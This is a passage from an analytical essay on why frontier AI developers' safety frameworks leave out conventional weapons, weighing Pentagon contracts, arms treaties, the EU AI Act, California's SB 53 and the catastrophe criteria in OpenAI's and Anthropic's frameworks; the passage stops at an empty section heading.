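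Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. If that account is right, OpenAI also turned the request down and kept the customer, which is some evidence that developers don't give the military whatever it wants. The clause concerns how often a model refuses, so it bears only indirectly on capability thresholds, which concern what a model could do if it didn't refuse. But a developer whose customer is pressing it to reduce refusals has an obvious reason not to write down new grounds for refusing.

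### How much money is at stake

OpenAI's contract runs for two years, so its ceiling averages $100 million a year. By the companies' own figures, OpenAI's sales were running at about $10 billion a year in the summer of 2025 and Anthropic's at about $5 billion. If the other contracts also run for two years, the annual ceiling equals about 1% of annual revenue for OpenAI, 2% for Anthropic, and 0.03% for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024. The share is much larger for xAI, whose sales were far smaller. The actual shares could be lower because the ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend.

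Military work also has drawbacks. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites a national commission on AI and security that found the Pentagon so slow and bureaucratic that it would be economically irrational for many start-ups even to try working with it. That matters less for a company as rich as Google. Still, it is hard to believe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all distort their safety policies for 2% of revenue or less. If commercial incentives explain the gap, they probably come from something other than these contracts.

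### Four commercial mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is that a developer omits the threshold to protect its current contracts. If its model crossed a conventional-weapons threshold, the developer might have to delay delivery or add safeguards that the customer didn't want. Either would hurt the developer's business, but only slightly, except perhaps at xAI.

Future contracts are a more plausible motive. The Intercept puts the Pentagon's budget at nearly a trillion dollars, and 1% of a trillion would be $10 billion, a hundred times OpenAI's yearly ceiling. The market is also growing. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted that it had announced agreements with eight AI companies on May 1 and complained that it had released almost no details of the terms. Six of the eight, counting SpaceX as the new owner of xAI, are among the companies whose frameworks METR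 compared. Arms makers are potential customers too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that defense contractors have formed partnerships with prominent AI companies to develop military applications. Because these contractors design weapons, a threshold for weapons design would affect them more than almost anyone.

The best insider support for this mechanism comes from Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, often gave feedback on its military usage policies, and left in June 2025. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she writes that developers' policies on military use are vague and change often, and that this lets their leaders preserve "optionality".

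Her main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. OpenAI said the trial would have to comply with its usage policy, which banned helping to build weapons. But the policy left unclear whether a tool that turns spoken commands into digital ones counts as part of the weapon, and the trial's compliance depends on that. OpenAI's current policy bans work on conventional weapons by name, but it also allows case-by-case exceptions for national security partners, so the company keeps much of its freedom to take defense work.

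A capability threshold limits a company's freedom because it commits the company in advance to act on a test result. If leaders value their freedom as much as Shoker suggests, they would have a reason to avoid a threshold even when no particular contract was at risk. Shoker is writing about usage policies, though, so applying her argument to thresholds is an inference.

Fear of the government could influence even a company that expects no military sales. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract limits. A federal judge overturned the designation in August. Other developers may have concluded that it was a bad time to publish a document that treats military capabilities as dangerous. This might help explain why nobody filled the gap in 2026, but it does little to explain why the gap already existed.

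The remaining mechanism concerns civilian engineering customers. A filter that blocks help with guided weapons would sometimes mistakenly block an engineer working on a delivery drone or a satellite. A developer could easily lose more from annoying such customers than from losing a military contract.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in biology. Anthropic (2025) named Benchling and Biomni as organizations that use Claude for biological research, and acknowledged that malicious actors could misuse the same capabilities. The company still added filters, but limited them to a narrow set of tasks. The risk of annoying civilian customers therefore did not prevent a biological threshold. That risk might matter more in engineering, where civilian work overlaps more with weapons work and it is less clear which tasks to block. Of the four mechanisms, this one gives the best reason to avoid even a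 threshold aimed purely at amateurs and criminals.

### Exempting military customers

One objection to all three mechanisms that involve the government is that a developer could set a threshold and exempt the military from the resulting safeguards. Anthropic has similarly exempted some trusted users from its biological filters since it introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025. It vets these users manually, checking whether the organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how it protects information.

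The Pentagon would pass the first check easily and could presumably meet the security requirements. Complying with the company's policies would be harder because Anthropic's usage policy forbids weapons development, but Anthropic can already tailor that rule in contracts with certain government customers. The developer would lose only the customers who failed the vetting, so the direct cost to its defense business would be small.

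Customers other than the Pentagon would be harder to vet. A developer would have to decide which foreign militaries and arms makers qualify, and it could lose a sale or offend an allied government by turning one down. But developers that sell to foreign militaries have to make such choices even without a threshold.

A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that an exemption would protect the sale but wouldn't keep the test result private. If the developer followed OpenAI's practice of publishing test results, it would have to announce that its model can help people build missiles while selling that model to armed forces. In March 2026, protesters displayed "killer robots" in front of Capitol Hill to object to OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and a published finding of this kind would have been very useful to them.

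Shoker recalls that in 2018 Google described its object-detection software for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, as "non-offensive". She suggests that such language may be a way to dampen criticism from employees and the public. A company that prefers to describe its military products this way would be unlikely to want a threshold that requires it to discuss weapons plainly.

Finding that a model has dangerous capabilities could also have legal consequences. Khlaaf and colleagues note that US export controls already cover some military data, and they want restrictions on sensitive data to extend to the models trained on it. If a developer announced that its model had dangerous expertise in missile guidance, officials might restrict foreign access to the model, which could easily cost the developer more than a $200 million contract is worth. California adds to the risk by requiring large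 developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a new threshold would no longer be a purely voluntary promise.

It's unclear how much weight this reply deserves. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest risk level in cybersecurity and released it anyway, so at least one developer can tolerate an alarming finding. Some military buyers might even find a model more attractive if it were found to have dangerous capabilities. The reply preserves the commercial explanation but changes the motive from protecting military revenue to avoiding bad publicity and regulation. A developer with no defense business would also worry about those, though probably less.

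### Evidence of a dropped threshold

The most direct evidence for the commercial explanation would be a document or testimony showing that a company dropped a proposed conventional-weapons threshold for business reasons. None appears to be public. The contract papers concern what the Pentagon bought, and The Intercept reports nothing in them about how the companies wrote their frameworks.

The two former OpenAI employees among the critics do not describe a dropped threshold either. Shoker might well have heard of one, given her work on military policy, but she draws only on public reporting in her essay, so her silence is weak evidence that no threshold was dropped. Khlaaf criticizes the companies' conflict of interest but does not claim to have seen a particular decision.

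A commercial motive might also leave no written trace, because employees who expect their leaders to reject a threshold may never propose one. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, since a lack of written evidence would fit whether or not the motive existed. Internal drafts would be more informative, especially those from April 2025, when OpenAI rearranged its list of risks, and from the five revisions in 2026 in which Anthropic kept "weapons development" as an example and put off evaluating it.

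## The case that lawful weapons are for governments to control

A developer with no defense business might still leave conventional weapons out of its safety framework. Governments may lawfully own missiles and drones, and someone has to design them. In democracies, armies answer to elected leaders, and the laws of war bind every army. A software company has no comparable authority. If it treats a model's skill at missile design as a danger in itself, it second-guesses a choice that states have the right to make, and a country's defenses start to depend on the opinions of a few executives.

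A Ukrainian workshop building attack drones to resist the Russian invasion needs much the same technical help as a militia building them to attack a market. The difference between the two is mostly legal, and deciding who may have weapons is normally a government's job. Nerve gas doesn't raise that question, because almost every government has promised never to possess it.

### What the treaties ban

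Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention has 187 parties, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention is similar. Under its *Article I*, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, each party also promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. These promises bind states rather than companies, but a company that sets a threshold for nerve agents has an agreed norm behind it and refuses very little that a customer could lawfully want.

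Nuclear weapons are a mixed case because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring the weapons.

For conventional weapons, the presumption is that states may have them. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires respect for "the legitimate interests of States to acquire conventional arms" for self-defense and peacekeeping, and to produce and trade them. It covers eight categories, from battle tanks and warships to missiles and small arms. A party may not approve a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, or one that it knows would be used for genocide or war crimes. It must also refuse exports that carry an overriding risk of certain other harms, such as terrorism. According to a United Nations history, also titled *Arms Trade Treaty*, importing states wanted the treaty to make clearer that they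 could choose their own weapons for self-defense. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Treaties ban some conventional weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbid their parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A separate protocol bans lasers designed to blind people.

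The last column below shows how many of the twelve developers in METR's comparison name each kind of weapon in the framework editions discussed above.

| Weapon | Position under treaties | Developers listing it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Banned for 187 states | 11 |
| Chemical | Banned for almost all states | 9, counting Naver's "biochemical weapons" |
| Nuclear | Five recognized powers, banned for other parties | 5 |
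| Radiological | No dedicated ban | 5 |
| Antipersonnel landmines | Banned for about 160 states | 0 |
| Cluster munitions | Banned for more than 100 states | 0 |
| Missiles, armed drones, artillery and most others | Lawful, with limits on transfers and use | 0 |

The frameworks follow the treaties only loosely. Five developers list radiological weapons, which no dedicated treaty bans, probably because the acronym CBRN includes them. None lists landmines or cluster munitions, although most of the world's governments have renounced them. If developers were following treaties, these would be the easiest conventional weapons to add. American companies may care less about treaties their own government hasn't joined, or developers may have been thinking about how many people a weapon can kill at once. The inclusion of biological and chemical weapons doesn't show whether developers were guided by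 treaties or by death tolls, because these weapons are both widely banned and potentially catastrophic.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, separates military from civilian uses. Article 2(3) of the text adopted by the Council of the European Union excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The same paragraph leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, didn't change the exclusion, as the current version of the Act's *Article 2* shows.

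The EU AI Act's official reasoning is close to the state-authority explanation. Recital 24, part of the law's preamble, describes national security as the sole responsibility of member states and calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption, however. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, although an army's use of a civilian product does not. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover.

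The exclusion is even less useful to frontier developers because it concerns AI *systems*. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI *models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must follow those rules even if an army also uses the model. A model built only for a defense ministry would be a harder case, since the member states' powers over national security might still take it outside the Act.

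The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for the most capable models. Its safety chapter applies to models, not systems. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

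Conventional weapons are not among the four, but the code doesn't rule them out. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to safety and public security. The list of possible sources they draw on includes CBRN capabilities and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". It's unclear whether "such" means weapons comparable to CBRN or weapons in general. If it means weapons in general, a developer should at least ask whether its model could help a militia build guided missiles, though it might conclude that the harm is too small to count as systemic. Signatories send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office, so a developer could have considered this without the public knowing.

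EU law therefore protects military use from civilian regulation, but it still allows rules about weapons, and the CBRN entry is one. A developer could set a threshold for amateurs seeking guided missiles without interfering with anything Article 2(3) protects.

### The federal exclusion in California

California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks, has a narrower exclusion. The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude "Lawful activity of the federal government" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion among the amendments to the bill.

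The likely reason for the exclusion is constitutional, since American states have little power to regulate the federal government's operations. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that legislators thought companies should stay out of decisions about weapons. It also doesn't cover foreign armies, armed groups or unlawful federal acts.

Nor can it explain why the law overlooks conventional weapons. Besides causing enough death or damage, a catastrophic incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

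- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder
- evading the control of its developer or user

The list doesn't include expert help with a missile, no matter who asks for it. A model that flew an armed drone and killed people could qualify under the second item, but only if no human was supervising it.

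The law lets developers add a conventional-weapons threshold. California might have trouble enforcing such a threshold, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks in this restricted sense. A developer worried about legal liability would therefore have less to fear from adding a conventional-weapons threshold than from adding another biological one.

Both laws single out CBRN weapons, as most frameworks do, but this agreement does not independently support the developers' choice, because lawmakers built on the frameworks. SB 53's findings credit the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, and *Recital 110* of the AI Act attributes its concern with CBRN to "international approaches". The laws came too late to explain why developers originally left conventional weapons out, but they may help explain why the gap persists,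 because a developer that only wants to comply has little legal reason to fill it.

### What officials and developers want

American defense officials want the government to decide how it uses AI. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military use. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said in September that he wants software available for all lawful purposes. Michael suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms.

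Some company leaders accept military work but want a say in how their technology is used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In Constantin's account, he objected to "all lawful uses" because American law permits the surveillance he wanted to exclude. This objection directly challenges the state-authority view that legality is enough.

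OpenAI's national security chief instead defended a technical limit, writing on X that OpenAI provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud. She said this ensures that nobody can integrate them directly into weapons or sensors. The limit restricts where a model runs, but a military engineer could still use a cloud model to help design a missile.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind researcher, makes the most detailed argument for a company role. It proposes that a company refuse to let its AI select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or to use bulk data to profile people who aren't already under investigation. A customer that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show the company the legal memos explaining why its intended uses are lawful, and the company could still decline.

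Yet the proposal gives governments and company leaders a lot of discretion. A seven-person review body would assess contracts but couldn't block them, and its main power would be to tell the company's AI staff each year how often leaders had overridden its findings. The company would not dictate operational procedures to the military. It could retire the proposed standards if Congress passed laws at least as strict. The researcher presents the arrangement as a stopgap until legislators act.

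The proposal also explicitly permits research and development on autonomous systems, as long as nobody uses them against real targets. It rejects "all lawful use" but does not call for limits on weapons design. Amodei's two limits do not cover weapons design either. This gives the state-authority explanation some support, because people who disagree about targeting and surveillance seem to share the assumption that an army may get help designing its weapons. But they may equally have concentrated on the uses that were causing disputes at the time.

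The researcher adds that companies have a selfish reason to care, because they could be held liable. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the defense contractor CACI for harms connected to services it had provided under government direction. No court has yet held an AI company liable on a comparable theory, but the case suggests that a government's instructions don't always relieve a contractor of responsibility.

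Expertise is another argument for involving developers. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that militaries around the world worry they lack the AI knowledge to update their own rules. They want AI researchers to take part at every stage of regulation. Governments could still make the final decision, but they would need someone to tell them what a model can do, and a capability test would provide that information.

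Governments have made little progress on rules specific to military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how armed forces design, validate or deploy it. Hiebert reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade without success, and that only 35 of the 85 countries at a recent summit on military AI signed its final agreement. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused.

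This weakens the practical case for waiting for governments, but it doesn't give companies the authority to act in their place. A state that declines to restrict a weapon may have decided it wants the weapon. The laws of war also apply to an army that uses AI.

### Armed groups and hostile states

The argument from sovereignty is strongest when the customer is the developer's own government. Suppose the Pentagon wants help designing a lawful missile, and a developer's framework classifies that help as too dangerous to provide. An elected government could reasonably object that the company has replaced the country's defense policy with its own. The objection is weaker if the framework exempts vetted military customers, but it would still apply if the company insisted on doing the vetting itself.

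Allied governments have a similar claim, but the developer's own government usually wants a say in what they buy. A company can respect both by selling only where export authorities allow it.

The argument is harder to defend when it comes to hostile states. The Arms Trade Treaty recognizes that all states, including Russia and Iran, have a right to self-defense and a legitimate interest in acquiring arms. If sovereignty required companies to stay neutral about lawful weapons, an American developer would have no more reason to refuse an Iranian missile engineer than an American one. It is hard to imagine an American developer defending that position, or its government tolerating it. In practice, such a company respects its own government's authority, which gives it a reason to check whether its model could help adversaries.

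Armed groups and lone attackers have no sovereign claim to weapons. The treaty's preamble stresses the need to keep weapons from unauthorized users, including for terrorism, and recognizes that industry can voluntarily support the treaty's aims. A developer that blocked amateurs from getting help with guided missiles would be doing what governments have asked for, so respect for state authority favors a threshold for such help.

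A developer's conventional-weapons threshold could exempt anyone with a suitable government contract or export license, so that officials rather than the company would decide who counts as a lawful user.

### Whether export controls already cover the gap

A defender of the state-authority explanation can reply that a company rule would be redundant because governments already control the spread of weapons to armed groups and hostile states. Export controls, sanctions and criminal law cover a lot, but they apply unevenly to a model's advice.

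The Arms Trade Treaty hardly covers technical information. It regulates transfers of weapons, ammunition, and parts that someone could assemble into a weapon, and an explanation of how to build a guidance system does not fall into any of these categories.

Sanctions and national export laws go further. The European Union (2024) extended its ban on exporting dual-use goods and technology to Belarus. It also banned sending technology through Belarus if it might contribute to that country's military. The EU's export rules for weapons similarly cover military technology as well as equipment. American arms-export rules are broader still. A company generally needs a license to give foreigners controlled technical data about weapons, or to help them design or manufacture weapons. On its face, the rule about helping foreigners describes a model coaching an Iranian engineer through a missile design.

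Applying these laws to a chatbot is difficult. Regulators wrote them for exporters that know roughly who their customers are and what they are sending. A model answers millions of people, some of whom hide their identity or location, and it can work out a design from publicly available physics and engineering. Export law generally doesn't restrict published information, so it could be unclear whether the law covers a model that combines textbook knowledge into something useful. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, officials have no later transaction to license.

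Export law also mostly concerns foreigners. An American who asks an American company's model for help with an attack in America isn't exporting anything. Criminal law applies to some of these cases, since it's a crime in the United States to teach someone to make a bomb if you know they intend to use it for violence. But that offense depends on what the teacher knew or intended, so it's hard to apply to a company whose model gave the instructions without anyone there noticing.

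Some of these gaps may narrow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to follow their limits on AI hardware with similar limits on software and algorithms. For now, the controls mainly restrict what a company may supply, and they don't generally require it to measure, before release, how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A company that wants to obey export law still has a good reason to run such tests, because it can't easily avoid giving illegal help without knowing what help its model can give. Anthropic has also reported that people sought missile assistance from Claude despite the legal prohibitions.

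A bigger problem with the claim that existing law makes a threshold redundant is that biological and chemical weapons also face export controls, sanctions and criminal penalties, on top of treaties that ban them. By this reasoning, the biological threshold would be the most redundant in the frameworks, yet developers have worked hardest on it.

Developers' usage policies are also difficult to reconcile with the idea that companies have no role in controlling weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid ordinary customers to develop conventional weapons, and both allow for special arrangements with governments. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that defer to states about military customers and feel free to restrict everyone else. They could have made the same distinction in their safety frameworks.

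## The case that frameworks are meant only for catastrophes

According to the catastrophe-focus explanation, safety frameworks add scrutiny for the few events that a society could neither absorb nor undo, while ordinary rules, filters and account bans deal with everything else. Usage policies already cover many harms that nobody expects to find in a framework, such as fraud and harassment, and conventional weapons may be another. This would explain, better than deference to governments does, why OpenAI and Anthropic forbid most customers to develop weapons but set no threshold for conventional weapons.

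### Why a virus is different from a bomb

The damage from conventional weapons grows roughly in proportion to the effort behind them. An attacker who wants to kill twice as many people needs about twice as many bombs, and has to make, hide and deliver each one without being caught. A contagious virus copies itself, so one release by a handful of people could kill millions, and nobody could undo it. The same amount of help from a model could therefore matter far more in biology than in drone building. OpenAI reasons this way about novel biological agents, which it thinks could kill millions of people while society has few safeguards against them.

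The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- The model adds to the danger that existing tools, such as search engines, already create.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, such as serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to extreme harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, with too little warning for developers to react.

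The Forum then explains its three domains. CBRN weapons could let people with limited resources do widespread, irreversible harm. A cyberattack could hit several critical systems at once. Autonomous AI behavior has no precedent, and systems that improve themselves could shorten the time available to deal with every other risk. The Forum adds that countries generally agree about these dangers and that international law already covers some of them. It cites Britain's National Risk Register as an example of how governments define a catastrophe, with a threshold of more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

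Few attacks by amateurs with conventional weapons would come near 1,000 deaths, so the Forum's reasoning has some merit. It applies less well to chemical weapons, because nerve gas doesn't spread from person to person and a larger attack needs more gas. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. A month later a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168. A competent sarin attack could have killed far more people, so it's fair to judge chemical weapons by how many people they could kill. But then a developer should judge large groups of armed drones the same way.

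OpenAI partly concedes this point. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and prioritizes biological tests, but it keeps both in the same tracked category.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has turned the idea of a catastrophe into a checklist of five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework. A risk must meet all five before OpenAI commits to measuring it at each major release. OpenAI has not published an assessment of conventional weapons, so the last two columns are an interpretation.

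| Criterion | What it requires | Amateurs and armed groups | Hostile states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm | Yes for an attack, doubtful for thousands of deaths | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Disputed | Disputed |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Rarely | Yes, in a war |
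| Net new | An outcome out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Yes for guided weapons, no for truck bombs | Only if the model makes weapons much cheaper or more numerous |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Yes | Yes for strikes, less clearly for an arms race |

Attacks by amateurs fall short mainly on severity. The Oklahoma City bombing was one of the worst attacks of its kind, and its death toll was still far below OpenAI's threshold. AI help with a similar bomb would also fail the "net new" criterion, since the bombers built theirs without AI.

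Guided weapons are a better candidate. Armies have had missiles for decades, but a militia that built its own would be a new actor with an old weapon, and OpenAI counts that as net new. OpenAI's biological threshold likewise concerns people gaining the ability to make known agents.

Hostile states present the reverse difficulty. A war can easily kill thousands, but the states most likely to fight one already have missiles. To add to the danger, a model would have to let them build weapons at a scale or cost they couldn't manage before.

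OpenAI could therefore apply its criteria in good faith and leave out conventional weapons for both groups, but that depends on how it adds up deaths. Its definition of severe harm sets no time limit and doesn't require a single event. Its High threshold for biology is based on a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, and the one for cyberattack is based partly on a greater volume of existing attacks. If frequency counts in those categories, it should also count for drones. If a model enabled 100 armed groups to build guided drones, and each group killed 30 people a year, the total would be 3,000 deaths a year, although no single attack would look like a catastrophe.

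### What OpenAI did with other risks

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that severity alone doesn't put a risk on its main list. Although a nuclear explosion is undoubtedly severe, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list in 2025, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion altogether because persuasion did not fit the criteria and, in its view, many of the problems needed societal solutions.

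These decisions suggest that OpenAI uses its criteria to narrow the list, even when the subject is alarming. OpenAI gave reasons for the other two, which makes its silence on conventional weapons more noticeable.

A capability that fails the five criteria still belongs on the research list if it has "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". Helping a hostile state's missile program seems to meet that lower standard. A focus on catastrophes can explain why conventional weapons have no full threshold, but it does not easily explain why they are missing from the research list.

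### The lower bar in California law

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. Under the enacted text, as archived by AGORA, a risk is catastrophic if a developer can foresee that its model might contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same figures.

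Conventional weapons can reach these figures. Suppose an armed group attacks a city with drones, and each strike kills two people. The 26th strike would bring the death toll to 52, passing the law's threshold of more than 50. Serious injuries count too, so if each strike also badly injured three people, 11 strikes would pass the threshold with 55 casualties. Reaching 2,000 deaths, the least that OpenAI's "thousands" could mean, would take 1,000 strikes at two deaths each.

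The 26 strikes would have to form one "incident", a term missing from the law's list of definitions. A single coordinated raid would presumably qualify, but the same strikes spread over six months probably would not.

Harm that passes the threshold counts only if it also comes through one of the law's three pathways: expert-level help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, or escape from human control. Most help with conventional weapons fits none of them. The 26 strikes could count if a model had flown the drones unsupervised, but generally not if it had only helped design them. Advice on missile guidance could count if the missile carried nerve gas, since guidance might be part of the release, but not if the warhead was explosive. Lawful killing in war isn't murder, so most military use would fall outside the second pathway even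 without the law's exclusion for the federal government.

The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. Much of what an amateur needs to know about drones and rockets is in textbooks and hobbyist forums, so this exclusion would remove part of the remaining coverage.

Many conventional attacks would thus meet the figures in SB 53, but the list of pathways excludes most of them. California's legislators therefore can't have left these weapons out only because the death tolls were too low. The law's annual review is also unlikely to correct the omission. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of covered models and developers, but this duty doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

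Lowering the bar from thousands of deaths to 50 did not bring conventional weapons into the companies' compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its four risk areas are cyberattack, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 has a similar list of cyberattack, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control.

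This is evidence against the view that severity alone keeps conventional weapons out, but it isn't very strong, because companies write compliance documents to satisfy regulators and OpenAI's four areas match those in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows the influence of regulators more clearly. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it included harmful manipulation in the compliance document while describing its approach there as exploratory. So OpenAI will list a risk it doesn't yet have good tests for if a regulator asks it to, and no regulator has clearly asked about conventional weapons.

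### Cheap weapons in large numbers

The contrast between a virus and a bomb depends on conventional attacks staying expensive to scale up, which autonomy makes less certain. A skilled drone pilot can usually fly only one attack at a time, but software that finds targets can be copied to any number of drones at almost no cost. The attacker still has to buy the aircraft and explosives, but no longer needs a trained person to operate each weapon.

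Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military already uses small AI models at scale. These models have millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They run on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States restricts. Gupta and Reddie also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognize radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

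This makes mass attacks with cheap weapons more credible, but it also supports the catastrophe-focus explanation in a second way. If the model used in the weapon is small and specialized, a framework for frontier models covers the wrong system. A developer could test its largest model perfectly without affecting the software inside the drone.

The defense works only if the frontier model isn't involved in building the small one. Somebody has to collect and label the images, train the model, make it run on cheap hardware and connect it to the drone's controls. These are ordinary programming tasks, and frontier models are good at programming. A sensible threshold would therefore depend on whether a frontier model can guide an amateur through that work, even if it can't fly the drone itself.

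### Harm to the balance of power

Counting deaths and damage also misses some of the effects of weapons. A country that suddenly acquires much better missiles may coerce its neighbors without firing any, or frighten a rival into attacking first. Gupta and Reddie include "a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict" in their definition of AI weaponization, alongside physical, digital and psychological harm. Their definition would cover a system that let a small force neutralize a larger enemy's ships or aircraft, even by non-lethal means. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers such an advantage only once people die or lose a lot of money.

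Anthropic defines catastrophe differently, as existential threats, the destabilization of global systems and harms of similar scale. It gives no number of deaths, says that it is using the plain meaning of the words, and leaves statutory definitions such as California's to separate documents. A militia with a homemade missile clearly falls short of this standard, though a sudden change in the military balance between major powers could easily meet it.

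Anthropic has already made that judgment in its policy, which lists weapons development among the fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Severity therefore can't explain why Anthropic has no working test for large-scale weapons research. Anthropic gives reasons for evaluating only AI research, but none is that faster weapons research would do too little harm. A focus on catastrophes still explains Anthropic's approach in the case of amateurs.

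Anthropic takes a narrower view when it advises governments. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It asks lawmakers to concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research because it considers these risks severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The proposal includes automated research only in fields that could accelerate or amplify the other three risks, and faster missile development does not obviously do either.

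Anthropic treats weapons development as a potential threat to world order in its own policy but leaves it out of the risks it wants governments to regulate first. This may only reflect caution about what a legislature can define and enforce, and Anthropic says the set of covered risks may need to change. But someone who read only the proposal would conclude that the risk from conventional weapons was not severe enough to matter, which contradicts Anthropic's policy.

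### Missing the warning signs

Some critics agree that pandemics are the worst case but think developers pay too much attention to them. In their TIME essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the field has fixed on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglected terrorist organizations, states, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. They complain that some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic without saying whether the same model could help with a chemical or explosive attack. They argue that biological tests can't fill this gap because making a bomb involves different technical steps from making a virus.

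Their most interesting argument is that someone who uses AI to explore an explosive attack today may be practicing for a biological attack later, so a safety system that responds only to catastrophic threats would miss the earlier warning signs. If that is right, a developer that cares only about catastrophes still has a reason to watch for smaller attacks.

Hersman and Nelson don't give an example of an attacker who progressed in this way. Aum Shinrikyo is a partial example. It went in the opposite order, trying to spread anthrax in Tokyo before its sarin attacks, but its history suggests that a group bent on mass killing will try more than one method, and that interest in one weapon is evidence of interest in others.

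Hersman and Nelson's argument supports monitoring better than it supports a capability threshold. The warning sign is a person's behavior, which a developer finds by looking at how people use the model. A test showing that the model understands explosives doesn't identify who is asking about them. Anthropic already looks for conventional-weapons misuse without a threshold for it. A threshold could still help indirectly by turning voluntary monitoring into a commitment that the company had to keep and report on. Hersman and Nelson write about improvised explosives, so their argument applies to missiles and armed drones only by extension.

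### The cost of a longer list

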